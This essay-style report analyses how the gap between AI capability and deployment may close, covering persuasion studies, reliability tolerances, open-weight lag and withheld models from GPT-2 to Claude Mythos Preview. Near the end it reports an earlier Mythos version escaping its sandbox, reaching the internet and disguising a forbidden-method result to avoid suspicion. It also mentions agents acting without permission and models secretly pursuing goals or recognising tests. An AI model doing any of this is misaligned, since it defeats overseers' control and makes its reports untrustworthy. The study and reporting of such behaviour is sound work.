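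Human review also slows a project only slightly when another step already takes much longer. If an AI proposes a drug and the clinical trial takes five years, spending a week reviewing the proposal lengthens the project by less than half a per cent. Defenders against automated cyberattacks are in a much worse position, because the attacker does not have to wait for anyone's approval.

### Why advice is also a form of action

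An adviser affects the world through the people who follow its advice, and AI systems are already very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had talked to a chatbot about something unrelated.

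The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

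Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and length. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also limited one version of the AI to human speed and length. The coached debaters and the limited AI did equally well.

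The AI systems had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measured ability, not inclination. They covered text conversations only, and a change of opinion right after a chat may not last. The AI also persuaded by giving information, which can be legitimate. But the results matter for contained roles, because a model that drafts a payment order can also write the explanation that the clerk reads before approving it. Limiting the model to short, slow messages would help, but the limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Expertise may help a little, since the AI's advantage over people was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

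A developer can make manipulation less likely by changing what training rewards. Suppose one proposal would save the firm €100 and has a 50% chance of convincing the clerk, while another would save €80 and has a 90% chance. If the score is the expected saving, the second scores higher, at €72 to €50, so training favours the more persuasive advice. Drexler suggests scoring each proposal by what it would achieve if accepted. The first then scores higher, at €100 to €80, and being persuasive doesn't raise a proposal's score.

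This rule may be hard to follow. The firm sees results only for the proposals the clerk accepts, so somebody has to estimate what the rejected ones would have saved. Developers also compete for users, and Drexler warns that the most popular systems may be those with the most appealing advice.

Even an honest prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted AI gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI for the probability assuming that nobody will read its answer. The prediction then leaves out its own effect, but customers may still panic if they see the figure, so their proposal also has a second copy of the system judge whether to release it.

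### Who gains and who loses if the gap lasts

A developer that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally gains a private advantage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most valuable internal use is automating AI researchers' work. A company that uses its best model to build the next one could pull further and further ahead. For example, if its research ran 25% faster than a rival's, it would gain three months every year.

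The best objection is that the developer can't trust the model either. OpenAI's research agents, for example, still often needed human help with longer tasks. Withholding a model also loses the company sales that would help pay for the next one. The developer's advantage is therefore likely to be largest in work it can easily check, and it disappears if the company stops using the model even internally.

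Outsiders would also know less about what the most advanced models can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system. Public use also exposes faults, which companies often then fix, but internal use provides no such feedback. If only employees used a model, fewer people would discover its uses or dangers.

Secrecy is not complete. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and insiders talked to Mills. But outside testers see only what the company agrees to show them, and they may need its approval to publish, as METR did. Insiders can be mistaken or have their own reasons for talking.

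Access to withheld models could become a source of power, because developers would decide which firms and agencies get it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI might defeat a rival with a stronger case. If both sides had the same model, their efforts might largely cancel out, so unequal access could matter more than how persuasive the model is. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could secretly gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. But giving everyone the same access would mean giving it to criminals too. When a model can find unknown security flaws, letting defenders use it first is easier to justify than letting nobody or everybody use it. The concern then is who chooses the defenders and whether anyone can challenge the choice.

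A withheld model would also be a more attractive target for thieves, because they could not get the same abilities by paying for a subscription. Thieves would not be bound by the developer's restrictions, and many could tolerate an unreliable model. For a criminal who loses €100 when an attack fails and gains €5,000 when one works, any success rate above about 2% is profitable, whereas the invoice firm needs 99.6%. But a withheld model may be harder to steal, since fewer people can reach it and outsiders can't query it to train an imitation. A thief would also need a lot of computing power to run it at scale.

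The strongest argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the gap gives people time to prepare. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers have a model that finds them, and researchers can work on making models trustworthy. Karnofsky hoped that a tool AI could help solve the safety problem. But Stix and colleagues describe how a company might unknowingly hand its safety research to a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals.

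The delay lasts only until another developer releases something similar, and it helps only if people use the time well. Unused ability may also build up in the meantime. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if society promotes language models as tools while restricting agents, the tools' planning ability will be available to the first influential agents anyone builds. It suggests that speeding up agent research might therefore be safer. This advice makes sense only if restrictions are bound to fail, and following it would leave less time for safety research.

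### Three scenarios and the events of 2026

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2027, OpenBrain keeps its strongest model for internal research, and China soon steals it. OpenBrain later releases a smaller version of that model's successor to the public while moving on to still more powerful models. A leak then reveals that the latest model is misaligned. The story assumes that AI can take over most AI research within a few years, that security is too weak to stop a determined state, and that competitors are only months behind.

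Mills's report of much stronger unreleased models and insiders' fears about them fits part of this story. The story's assumption about research is still unproven, since Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area of research that Anthropic measured. The motives for withholding a model also differ. OpenBrain cites its model's danger but also wants to concentrate on research, whereas OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour.

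The Foresight Institute's tool-AI pathway describes a more hopeful future, in which society deliberately develops AI as powerful tools under human direction rather than as autonomous agents. It assumes that governments and companies can agree on this and that tools will be useful enough for people to keep to the agreement. In 2026, the leading companies instead kept building and selling agents. Many customers restricted those agents to narrow roles, but they could loosen the restrictions at any time. The gap in the tool-AI pathway is also of a different kind, because if developers never build the autonomy, there is much less of it to withhold, steal or release suddenly.

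Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to stay inside the companies that built them, perhaps for as long as they were in service. They assumed that AI would soon automate much of AI research, and that companies would cut back public releases to protect their lead. They also relied on industry forecasts, several of which placed human-level AI in or before 2030. In one forecast they quote, from March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. More than a year later, Anthropic said that Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code.

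The internal-only models of 2026 fit their main prediction, but the evidence for the commercial motive is weak. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month that it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not seem to have been hiding its progress. But a company can have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding a model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which mattered more.

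Stix and colleagues also wrote that internal deployment appeared to have no governance. They recommended testing models for hidden goals before internal use, restricting which employees could use them, creating a board to oversee these decisions, and sharing key information with governments. OpenAI's tests and monitoring for internal use partly meet these recommendations, but the company sets its own requirements and can change them.

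## Theory: whether the gap would close gradually or suddenly

How fast the gap closes depends partly on how quickly models become more reliable and on how much unreliability people will accept in different kinds of work. If they accept about the same amount everywhere, steady progress in reliability can close the gap suddenly.

### A model of how tasks open

A task's tolerance is the highest failure rate at which people will let a model do it alone. For the invoice firm, it was 0.44% when a failure cost €5,000, and a thousand times lower when a failure cost €5 million. Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time today, that this rate halves every six months, and that people hand over each task as soon as the failure rate drops below its tolerance.

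If tasks' error tolerances are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 10% to 0.01%, as many tasks fall between 10% and 1% as between 1% and 0.1%. The whole range is a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings of the error rate, so each halving opens about a tenth of the tasks. At one halving every six months, the gap takes about five years to close.

Now suppose that 80% of tasks have a tolerance between 0.5% and 1%, with the rest spread over the remaining range. Few tasks become open to the model in the first 20 months. Over the next six months, its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and that 80% becomes open, although the model is improving no faster than before.

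A single decision can also cover every task. If a regulator approves the model for all office work once its failure rate reaches 0.1%, every office task becomes open to the model at the same time, after 40 months in which none were.

| Time | Failure rate | Open, even spread | Open, 80% clustered | Open, one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
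| 20 months | 1% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 26 months | 0.5% | 43% | 87% | 0% |
| 3 years | 0.16% | 60% | 91% | 0% |
| 4 years | 0.04% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 years | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single approval for all tasks comes at the wrong time for most of them. If tolerances are evenly spread, a third of tasks need a failure rate below 0.1%, so the approval comes too early for them. The other two-thirds have waited longer than necessary, some by more than three years.

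Some mistakes do much more damage than others, which suggests that real tolerances for error are spread out. But few firms work out a tolerance for each task. Many will adopt whatever standard their insurer, auditor or software supplier sets, which would bunch tolerances together. All customers must also wait for the developer's decision to release a model, so the gap might partly close in one jump at release, then more slowly as customers apply their own tolerances.

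### How fast failure rates have fallen

The six-month halving time is only an assumption, and one broad study found much slower improvement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers that 41 models gave to text-based tasks from many occupations. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, ten halvings would take 22 to 28 years, and the cluster of tasks that opened in six months would take more than two years to open.

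These failure rates are far above the range in the model. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the failure rate fell from roughly 40% in the second quarter of 2024 to under 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Nobody knows whether it would fall at the same pace between 1% and 0.1%. An answer that needs editing is also a much milder failure than a payment to a fraudster.

In the same data, models' time horizon, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months. This is compatible with slow progress in reliability because doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, which is about what newer models gained every 2.7 months. A time horizon can therefore grow very fast while the failure rate on any one task hardly changes. Difficulty rises much more steeply with length in METR's software tasks, so the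 two measures should track each other more closely there.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish "crashing waves", in which models abruptly master a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which they improve a little at almost everything. They found mostly rising tides, and argue that this gives governments time to adapt. But gradual improvement would close the gap gradually only if people tolerate different failure rates. Models failed on about 50% of legal tasks and 31% of the written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. If failure rates halved every six months, a model would make up that difference in about four months. A thousandfold range in the failure rates people tolerate would therefore matter far more.

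### Routes to a sudden closure

Nobody can observe a model's true failure rate directly. After 300 trials without a failure, a firm can show only that the rate is below about 1%, even if it is really 0.01%. A new verification method, such as a dependable way to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, could prove the lower figure within days. If the failure rates that different tasks can tolerate are evenly spread, two-thirds of all tasks would then open to the model at once. The gap would close safely, because the model would already have been reliable enough for those tasks and people would now have evidence of it.

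The danger is that a method will only seem to work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were on the Princeton team that measured agents' reliability, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

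A rival that releases first changes the developer's incentives without making anyone's model more reliable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a leading developer that pauses to take extra precautions until a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity. The first developer to release may therefore be the one least worried about the risks.

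Releasing first is not always an advantage, however. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which introduced its driverless cars cautiously, did better than its more aggressive competitor Cruise. But regulators can take away a driverless-car company's licence, and AI developers might face no such penalty.

In an emergency, people may accept more risk because doing nothing has become worse. If an automated attack has shut down a hospital's computers, an untrusted AI that might repair them could be the best option. In the theoretical model, if tasks are evenly spread, a tenfold rise in every risk tolerance opens a third of them to the AI on the same day. The decision to use the AI may be right, but the AI is no safer than it was the day before, so the permission should cover only the emergency and end when it does.

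A state could also order a developer to hand over a withheld model. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI employee, predicted some form of US government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Bostrom warns that if a pause exempted national security, AI work would move from civilian to military use, with less openness and democratic oversight. The gap would then close only for the government.

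Theft has a similar effect for the thief, with the added problem that nobody else may know. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought. Their security may have improved since, but simple mistakes still happen. *AI #162*, a newsletter post on LessWrong, notes that news of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked because somebody had misconfigured a content management system. That leak exposed information about the model, and there is no sign that anyone took the model itself.

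Finally, a model may act without permission, as agents did in AISI's July 2026 tests. In that case, nobody has decided that the risk is acceptable.

| Route | What changes | Does the gap close safely? |
|---|---|---|
| New way to verify behaviour | People can show that the model is reliable | Yes, if the method is sound |
| Rival releases first | Waiting costs the developer customers | No, unless the developer's own model has passed its tests |
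| Emergency or state order | Doing nothing becomes more costly, or the state overrules the developer | No, although a limited order may be the lesser harm |
| Open-weight models catch up | Each user decides what to allow | No |
| Theft | The thief decides what to allow | No |
| Model acts without permission | Nobody has given approval | No |

### Open-weight models and how far behind they are

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. If such a model can do what a withheld model can, the developer's caution no longer protects the public from that ability. Users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

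Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It once estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. It puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags in some fields, including about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

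A lag in months can make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index in June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, equal to a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, although the models' practical value seems to be rising. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a commercial analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), judged in August that the best open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had raised Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

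These figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can use. A withheld model may be well ahead of anything on sale, in which case open models would take longer to match it. Open models might also advance more slowly if their makers could no longer learn from the newest closed models.

Still, suppose that an equivalent open model appears four to seven months after a developer decides to withhold its own. If the failure rate of the developer's model halves every six months, it would fall by about 37% to 55% in that time. At the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured, it would fall by only about 15% in seven months. Waiting for the model to become reliable is therefore unlikely to be enough. The delay is more useful to defenders, who can repair many software flaws in half a year. *AI #162* describes Anthropic offering Mythos to cyber defenders before a general release.

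Open models also allow outsiders to add abilities. *The Agency Overhang* (2023) argued that language models could already think well over short periods but were poor at carrying out long plans. A program that stores the model's notes and feeds it the next step might supply the missing skill within weeks or months. Developers would then have tested a fairly harmless model, while users ran a more dangerous combination of model and program. Companies have since built many agents this way. A developer can monitor or cut off such a program if it relies on a hosted model, but not if it runs on a downloaded one.

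### Would a drop-in worker make value jump?

So far we have assumed that people let a model do a task as soon as they trust it. In practice, a firm also has to fit the model into its work. Aschenbrenner argues that this delay makes the gap more likely to close suddenly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in "Situational Awareness" that intermediate models need a lot of tedious preparation before they are useful, because firms have to change how they work and build software around them. He expects better models to arrive before most firms have finished. Eventually, he predicts, there will be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new employee does, reads its documents, uses its software and completes projects lasting weeks. Firms could adopt it quickly because it needs much less preparation, and the economic value of AI would jump in what he calls a "sonic boom".

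Suppose the invoice firm needs 18 months to connect a model to its ledger and supplier records, and a better model comes out every six months. By the time the firm finishes, its model is three generations old. If an agent could instead log in to the clerk's existing software and start within two weeks, the firm might go from almost no automation to nearly complete automation in a month. Thousands of other firms could do so at about the same time.

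This argument is about how easily a firm can install a model, not whether the firm trusts it. A drop-in worker with access to the bank still has to meet the firm's tolerance of 0.44%, and it probably needs wider access than a model in a fixed workflow. But if the firm has been waiting for proof of reliability, easy installation removes the delay between getting that proof and using the model. The gap would close most abruptly if a model that needs no preparation received general approval.

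Narayanan and Kapoor consider sudden economic effects of this kind "implausible". They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people adopting those products, and argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work, which took decades.

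Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars have needed more than two decades because each round of learning took place on real roads and could be only somewhat larger than the last.

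The two sides disagree about what it takes to learn a job. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a clever employee five minutes into their first day, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or message history. He thinks models that can read very long texts could catch up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so models have to learn it separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. A human clerk picks up this knowledge by doing the work and making small mistakes. An AI agent might learn it the same way, but only if the firm lets it act before it is fully reliable.

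Aschenbrenner concedes that social choices and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but he thinks that automating AI research alone would speed up progress dramatically. An AI company faces few of the usual barriers to adoption because it builds and uses the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually in AI research too. In any case, they say, the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That argument is weaker if a company deploys a powerful model internally.

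*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption is slow in safety-critical work, but argues that they use these points to understate AI's impact. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that even the social effects of current abilities over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess".

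One test of the dispute is how long a firm takes, after buying a general-purpose agent, to let it finish important work without review. Subscription counts would be less useful, because millions of people can buy an agent and barely use it. If Aschenbrenner is right, the delay should fall from many months to a few weeks when a drop-in worker goes on sale, and firms that ignored earlier models should catch up with those that spent years preparing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the early firms should keep their lead, and hospitals and banks should remain years behind software companies. The test works only if the model is on sale, because withholding it would also slow adoption.

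### Halting training and withholding use

A developer that does not trust its models can stop training new ones, or it can keep training them and restrict what they do. Either choice can lead to an abrupt change later, for different reasons.

If training stops while chip factories keep running, a compute overhang builds up. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold. If both trends continued during a two-year halt, the first new model could have about 100 times the effective computing power of the last. That is an increase of two factors of ten, while the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was between four and a half and six. Bostrom warns that progress after such a halt could be explosive, and that society would not have had the chance to get used to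 weaker systems first. If the halt lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on home computers, where no government could control them.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller overhang. Companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips, so some of the hardware would never be built. A strict halt would also limit the experiments researchers need to improve algorithms. The authorities could lift the limit in steps, for example by allowing training runs to grow threefold each year. The halt also would not make models more powerful at a given date than they would have been without it. The worry is how fast they would change after training restarted.

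If a developer keeps training models but withholds them from use, its stock of withheld capability grows, though this doesn't create a compute overhang. Suppose it releases nothing for two years while the failure rate of its internal models halves every six months. When it releases the latest model, the public gets all four halvings at once, and 40% of evenly spread tasks open up. The developer could avoid this jump by releasing each older model as soon as there was enough evidence to trust it. That doesn't work if every model fails its tests until a new alignment method fixes them all.

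*The Agency Overhang* recommends stopping large training runs and studying agents built from weak models before moving on to stronger ones. *LLMs as a planning overhang* recommends the opposite, speeding up work on agents. Stopping large training runs could create a compute overhang if the halt ended abruptly.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause at the end

In his paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

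Waiting may be better than launching immediately, since safety research can reduce the risk. But each year of waiting also costs people about a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes. In his basic model, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk if people launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, they should launch immediately.

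With an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives a recommended wait of zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting would reduce it so little. The recommended wait is about eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.2 years at 30%, and only 1.3 years at 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone.

In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom distinguishes a delay before the system exists from a delay afterwards. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. This advice favours withholding use over halting training, and keeping the gap between capability and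 deployment short.

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, but a 2003 paper of his showed that including them can, in theory, make very long delays best. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationist and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, draws the more moderate lesson that a pause near the end might make sense but would be risky.

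The models that developers withheld in 2026 were not superintelligent, and delaying them did not deprive anyone of centuries of life. The windfall is the more relevant part of the paper, since it could apply to any new model. But it is an assumption, and it depends on what researchers can learn from tests. In Bostrom's own model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. A few such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two. If the system also recognises tests, researchers may learn even less from a pause.

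Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It could also become permanent, because on every planned launch date there may be a reason to wait a little longer.

### Why a sudden closure is dangerous

When models are approved for one task at a time, the first users discover faults that the tests missed. Suppose a change in tax law on 1 January makes a model misdirect every payment, at a cost of €5,000 per batch. If ten firms are using the model and each processes 30 batches a day, the first day costs them €1.5 million. If a general approval in December has brought in a thousand firms, the first day costs them €150 million.

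Developers often fail to foresee how people will use a system. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its makers had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long. The consequences were minor because it was only a chatbot. An agent with access to thousands of bank accounts could do serious damage before anyone noticed a similar oversight.

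Sudden closure also makes correlated failure worse, because the firms would probably all adopt the same newly approved model. Automated systems can also react to each other. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed. Testing one trading program on its own could not have revealed that danger.

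People also need time to adjust. If a firm automates its payments over five years, its clerks can retrain or retire, and some will still know how to do the work when the model fails. If it automates them in a month, it may dismiss the clerks before it learns which ones it still needs. Courts, insurers and regulators learn from early cases, and if the gap closed suddenly, they would face thousands of cases before they had settled the first.

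### Why the gap can also widen suddenly

A serious incident can undo in a day trust that took years to build, partly for good statistical reasons. The invoice firm that began with no opinion about the model's failure rate let the model act alone after 223 clean batches. If the 224th goes wrong, the firm's estimate of the failure rate doubles to about 0.9%, and the clerk has to come back. It would take about a week, or another 224 clean batches, to restore the firm's confidence. If each failure cost €5 million, the firm would need about 225,000 more clean batches, which would take 20 years.

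An incident can also lower tolerances, even among people it did not affect. Suppose the failure rate has reached 0.1% and two-thirds of evenly spread tasks are open. If a scandal makes everyone ten times stricter, half of those tasks close again, and they take 20 months to reopen if the failure rate halves every six months. The added strictness may be an overreaction, or people may have learned that failures do more harm than they thought.

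The effect may differ between developers. Cruise lost its licence to operate driverless cars, but Waymo went on to lead the industry. Regulators can also respond with a specific safeguard instead of a ban. After the Flash Crash, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Such measures are harder to apply to AI models if nobody can tell whether a fault is limited to one model or shared by all models trained in a similar way.

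Within hours, a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers. But if the model's weights are public or stolen, only careful users will follow the restriction.

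## Case reports: models held back and later released

In February 2019, OpenAI decided not to publish the weights of GPT-2, its new language model, because it feared people might misuse them. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models developers withheld in 2026, but people were already arguing about whether a delay would help and whether OpenAI only wanted publicity.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

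OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable when the subject was common online, such as Brexit. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

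OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching how people used each one. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Each was two to three times the size of the one before. Partners in AI and security research received the larger versions early to study them.

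Some of the partners' results were reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI thought a usable detector of machine-written text would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, but its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output. Other results favoured release. When a team at Cornell asked people how credible GPT-2's text was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the smaller version already public scored 6.72. Publishing the full model would therefore add little to the harm the smaller one could do. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

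By then the delay did very little to keep similar models out of other hands. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as the original on most measures, and they published its weights before OpenAI published those of the original. OpenAI completed the last stage of its release anyway, partly to give future developers a full example of a staged release.

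Nine months without obvious misuse could mean that the fear was mistaken or premature. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay, which *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks would come true at some point, but that forecasters had "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, while the students' copy had cost 2,500 times as much.

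### LaMDA and the arrival of ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Google used the technology behind the scenes in its search engine, for example to recognise when somebody might need personal help and direct them to a suitable organisation. It did not turn LaMDA into a public rival to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

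At a company meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance with LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022) attributes this caution to the risk that answers that sounded right but were badly wrong would damage Google's reputation. This was mainly a doubt about reliability, since LaMDA could embarrass Google without anyone misusing it.

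Google's caution did not last long. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) describes a "code red" project and an internal memo that instructed the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other work. Employees were soon testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard. When one of them asked whether Google, which had just laid off 12,000 people, would lay off more, the chatbot replied that this was unlikely "according to my data base access", the kind of confident answer that Google's leaders had worried about. LaMDA did correctly answer a riddle about how many people were in a room, which ChatGPT got wrong.

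On 6 February 2023, less than two months after the meeting, Pichai (2023) announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that trusted testers could use Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. Google had announced LaMDA about 21 months earlier. It then opened Bard to more people, running it on a smaller version of the model. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google called public feedback the next critical step in improving Bard.

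Google had more to lose by waiting once ChatGPT was out. Its leaders may also have learned from ChatGPT that the public would put up with more mistakes than they had assumed, since it was hugely popular despite often being confidently wrong. Employees noticed Apprentice Bard's answers getting better during the tests, but a few weeks of improvement can hardly explain why Google moved so fast after waiting so long.

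Clark's remark that the future was "locked up in a datacenter" comes from the same winter, after he had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. It appeared in *Import AI 316* (Clark, 2023), an issue of his newsletter dated 30 January 2023, a week before Pichai announced Bard. Willison reposted the passage on 5 February, a date easily mistaken for the original. The remark is about another Google model, MusicLM, which could turn a written description into music and which Google had "no plans" to release. Clark complained that companies were building remarkable systems and then deciding that the questions these raised were too big to be worth the risk. He wondered whether publicly funded research groups would have faced those questions more directly. The complaint applies equally well to LaMDA. It is also an odd complaint for Clark to make, since he had helped to manage the withholding of GPT-2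 and his new company would withhold a far more powerful model three years later.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model could find security flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In FFmpeg, a widely used media library, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times.

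Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%. On a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A developer that followed only CyberGym would have seen the failure rate halve and might have missed the ninetyfold jump in exploit writing, the more dangerous skill.

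Anthropic held the model back mainly because criminals or hostile states might use it, but the company also had some doubts about the model itself. During internal use, an earlier version broke out of a sandbox, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Another time, the model got an answer by a forbidden method and tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic said that the final version did such things less often than Opus 4.6 and was its best-aligned model so far, but that its mistakes could do more damage because it was more capable. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. It warned the few partners given access not to let the model work unsupervised where its actions might be hard to reverse.

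More than 40 organisations initially had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined Project Glasswing, in which they used the model for defence and Anthropic shared what it learned. By early June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

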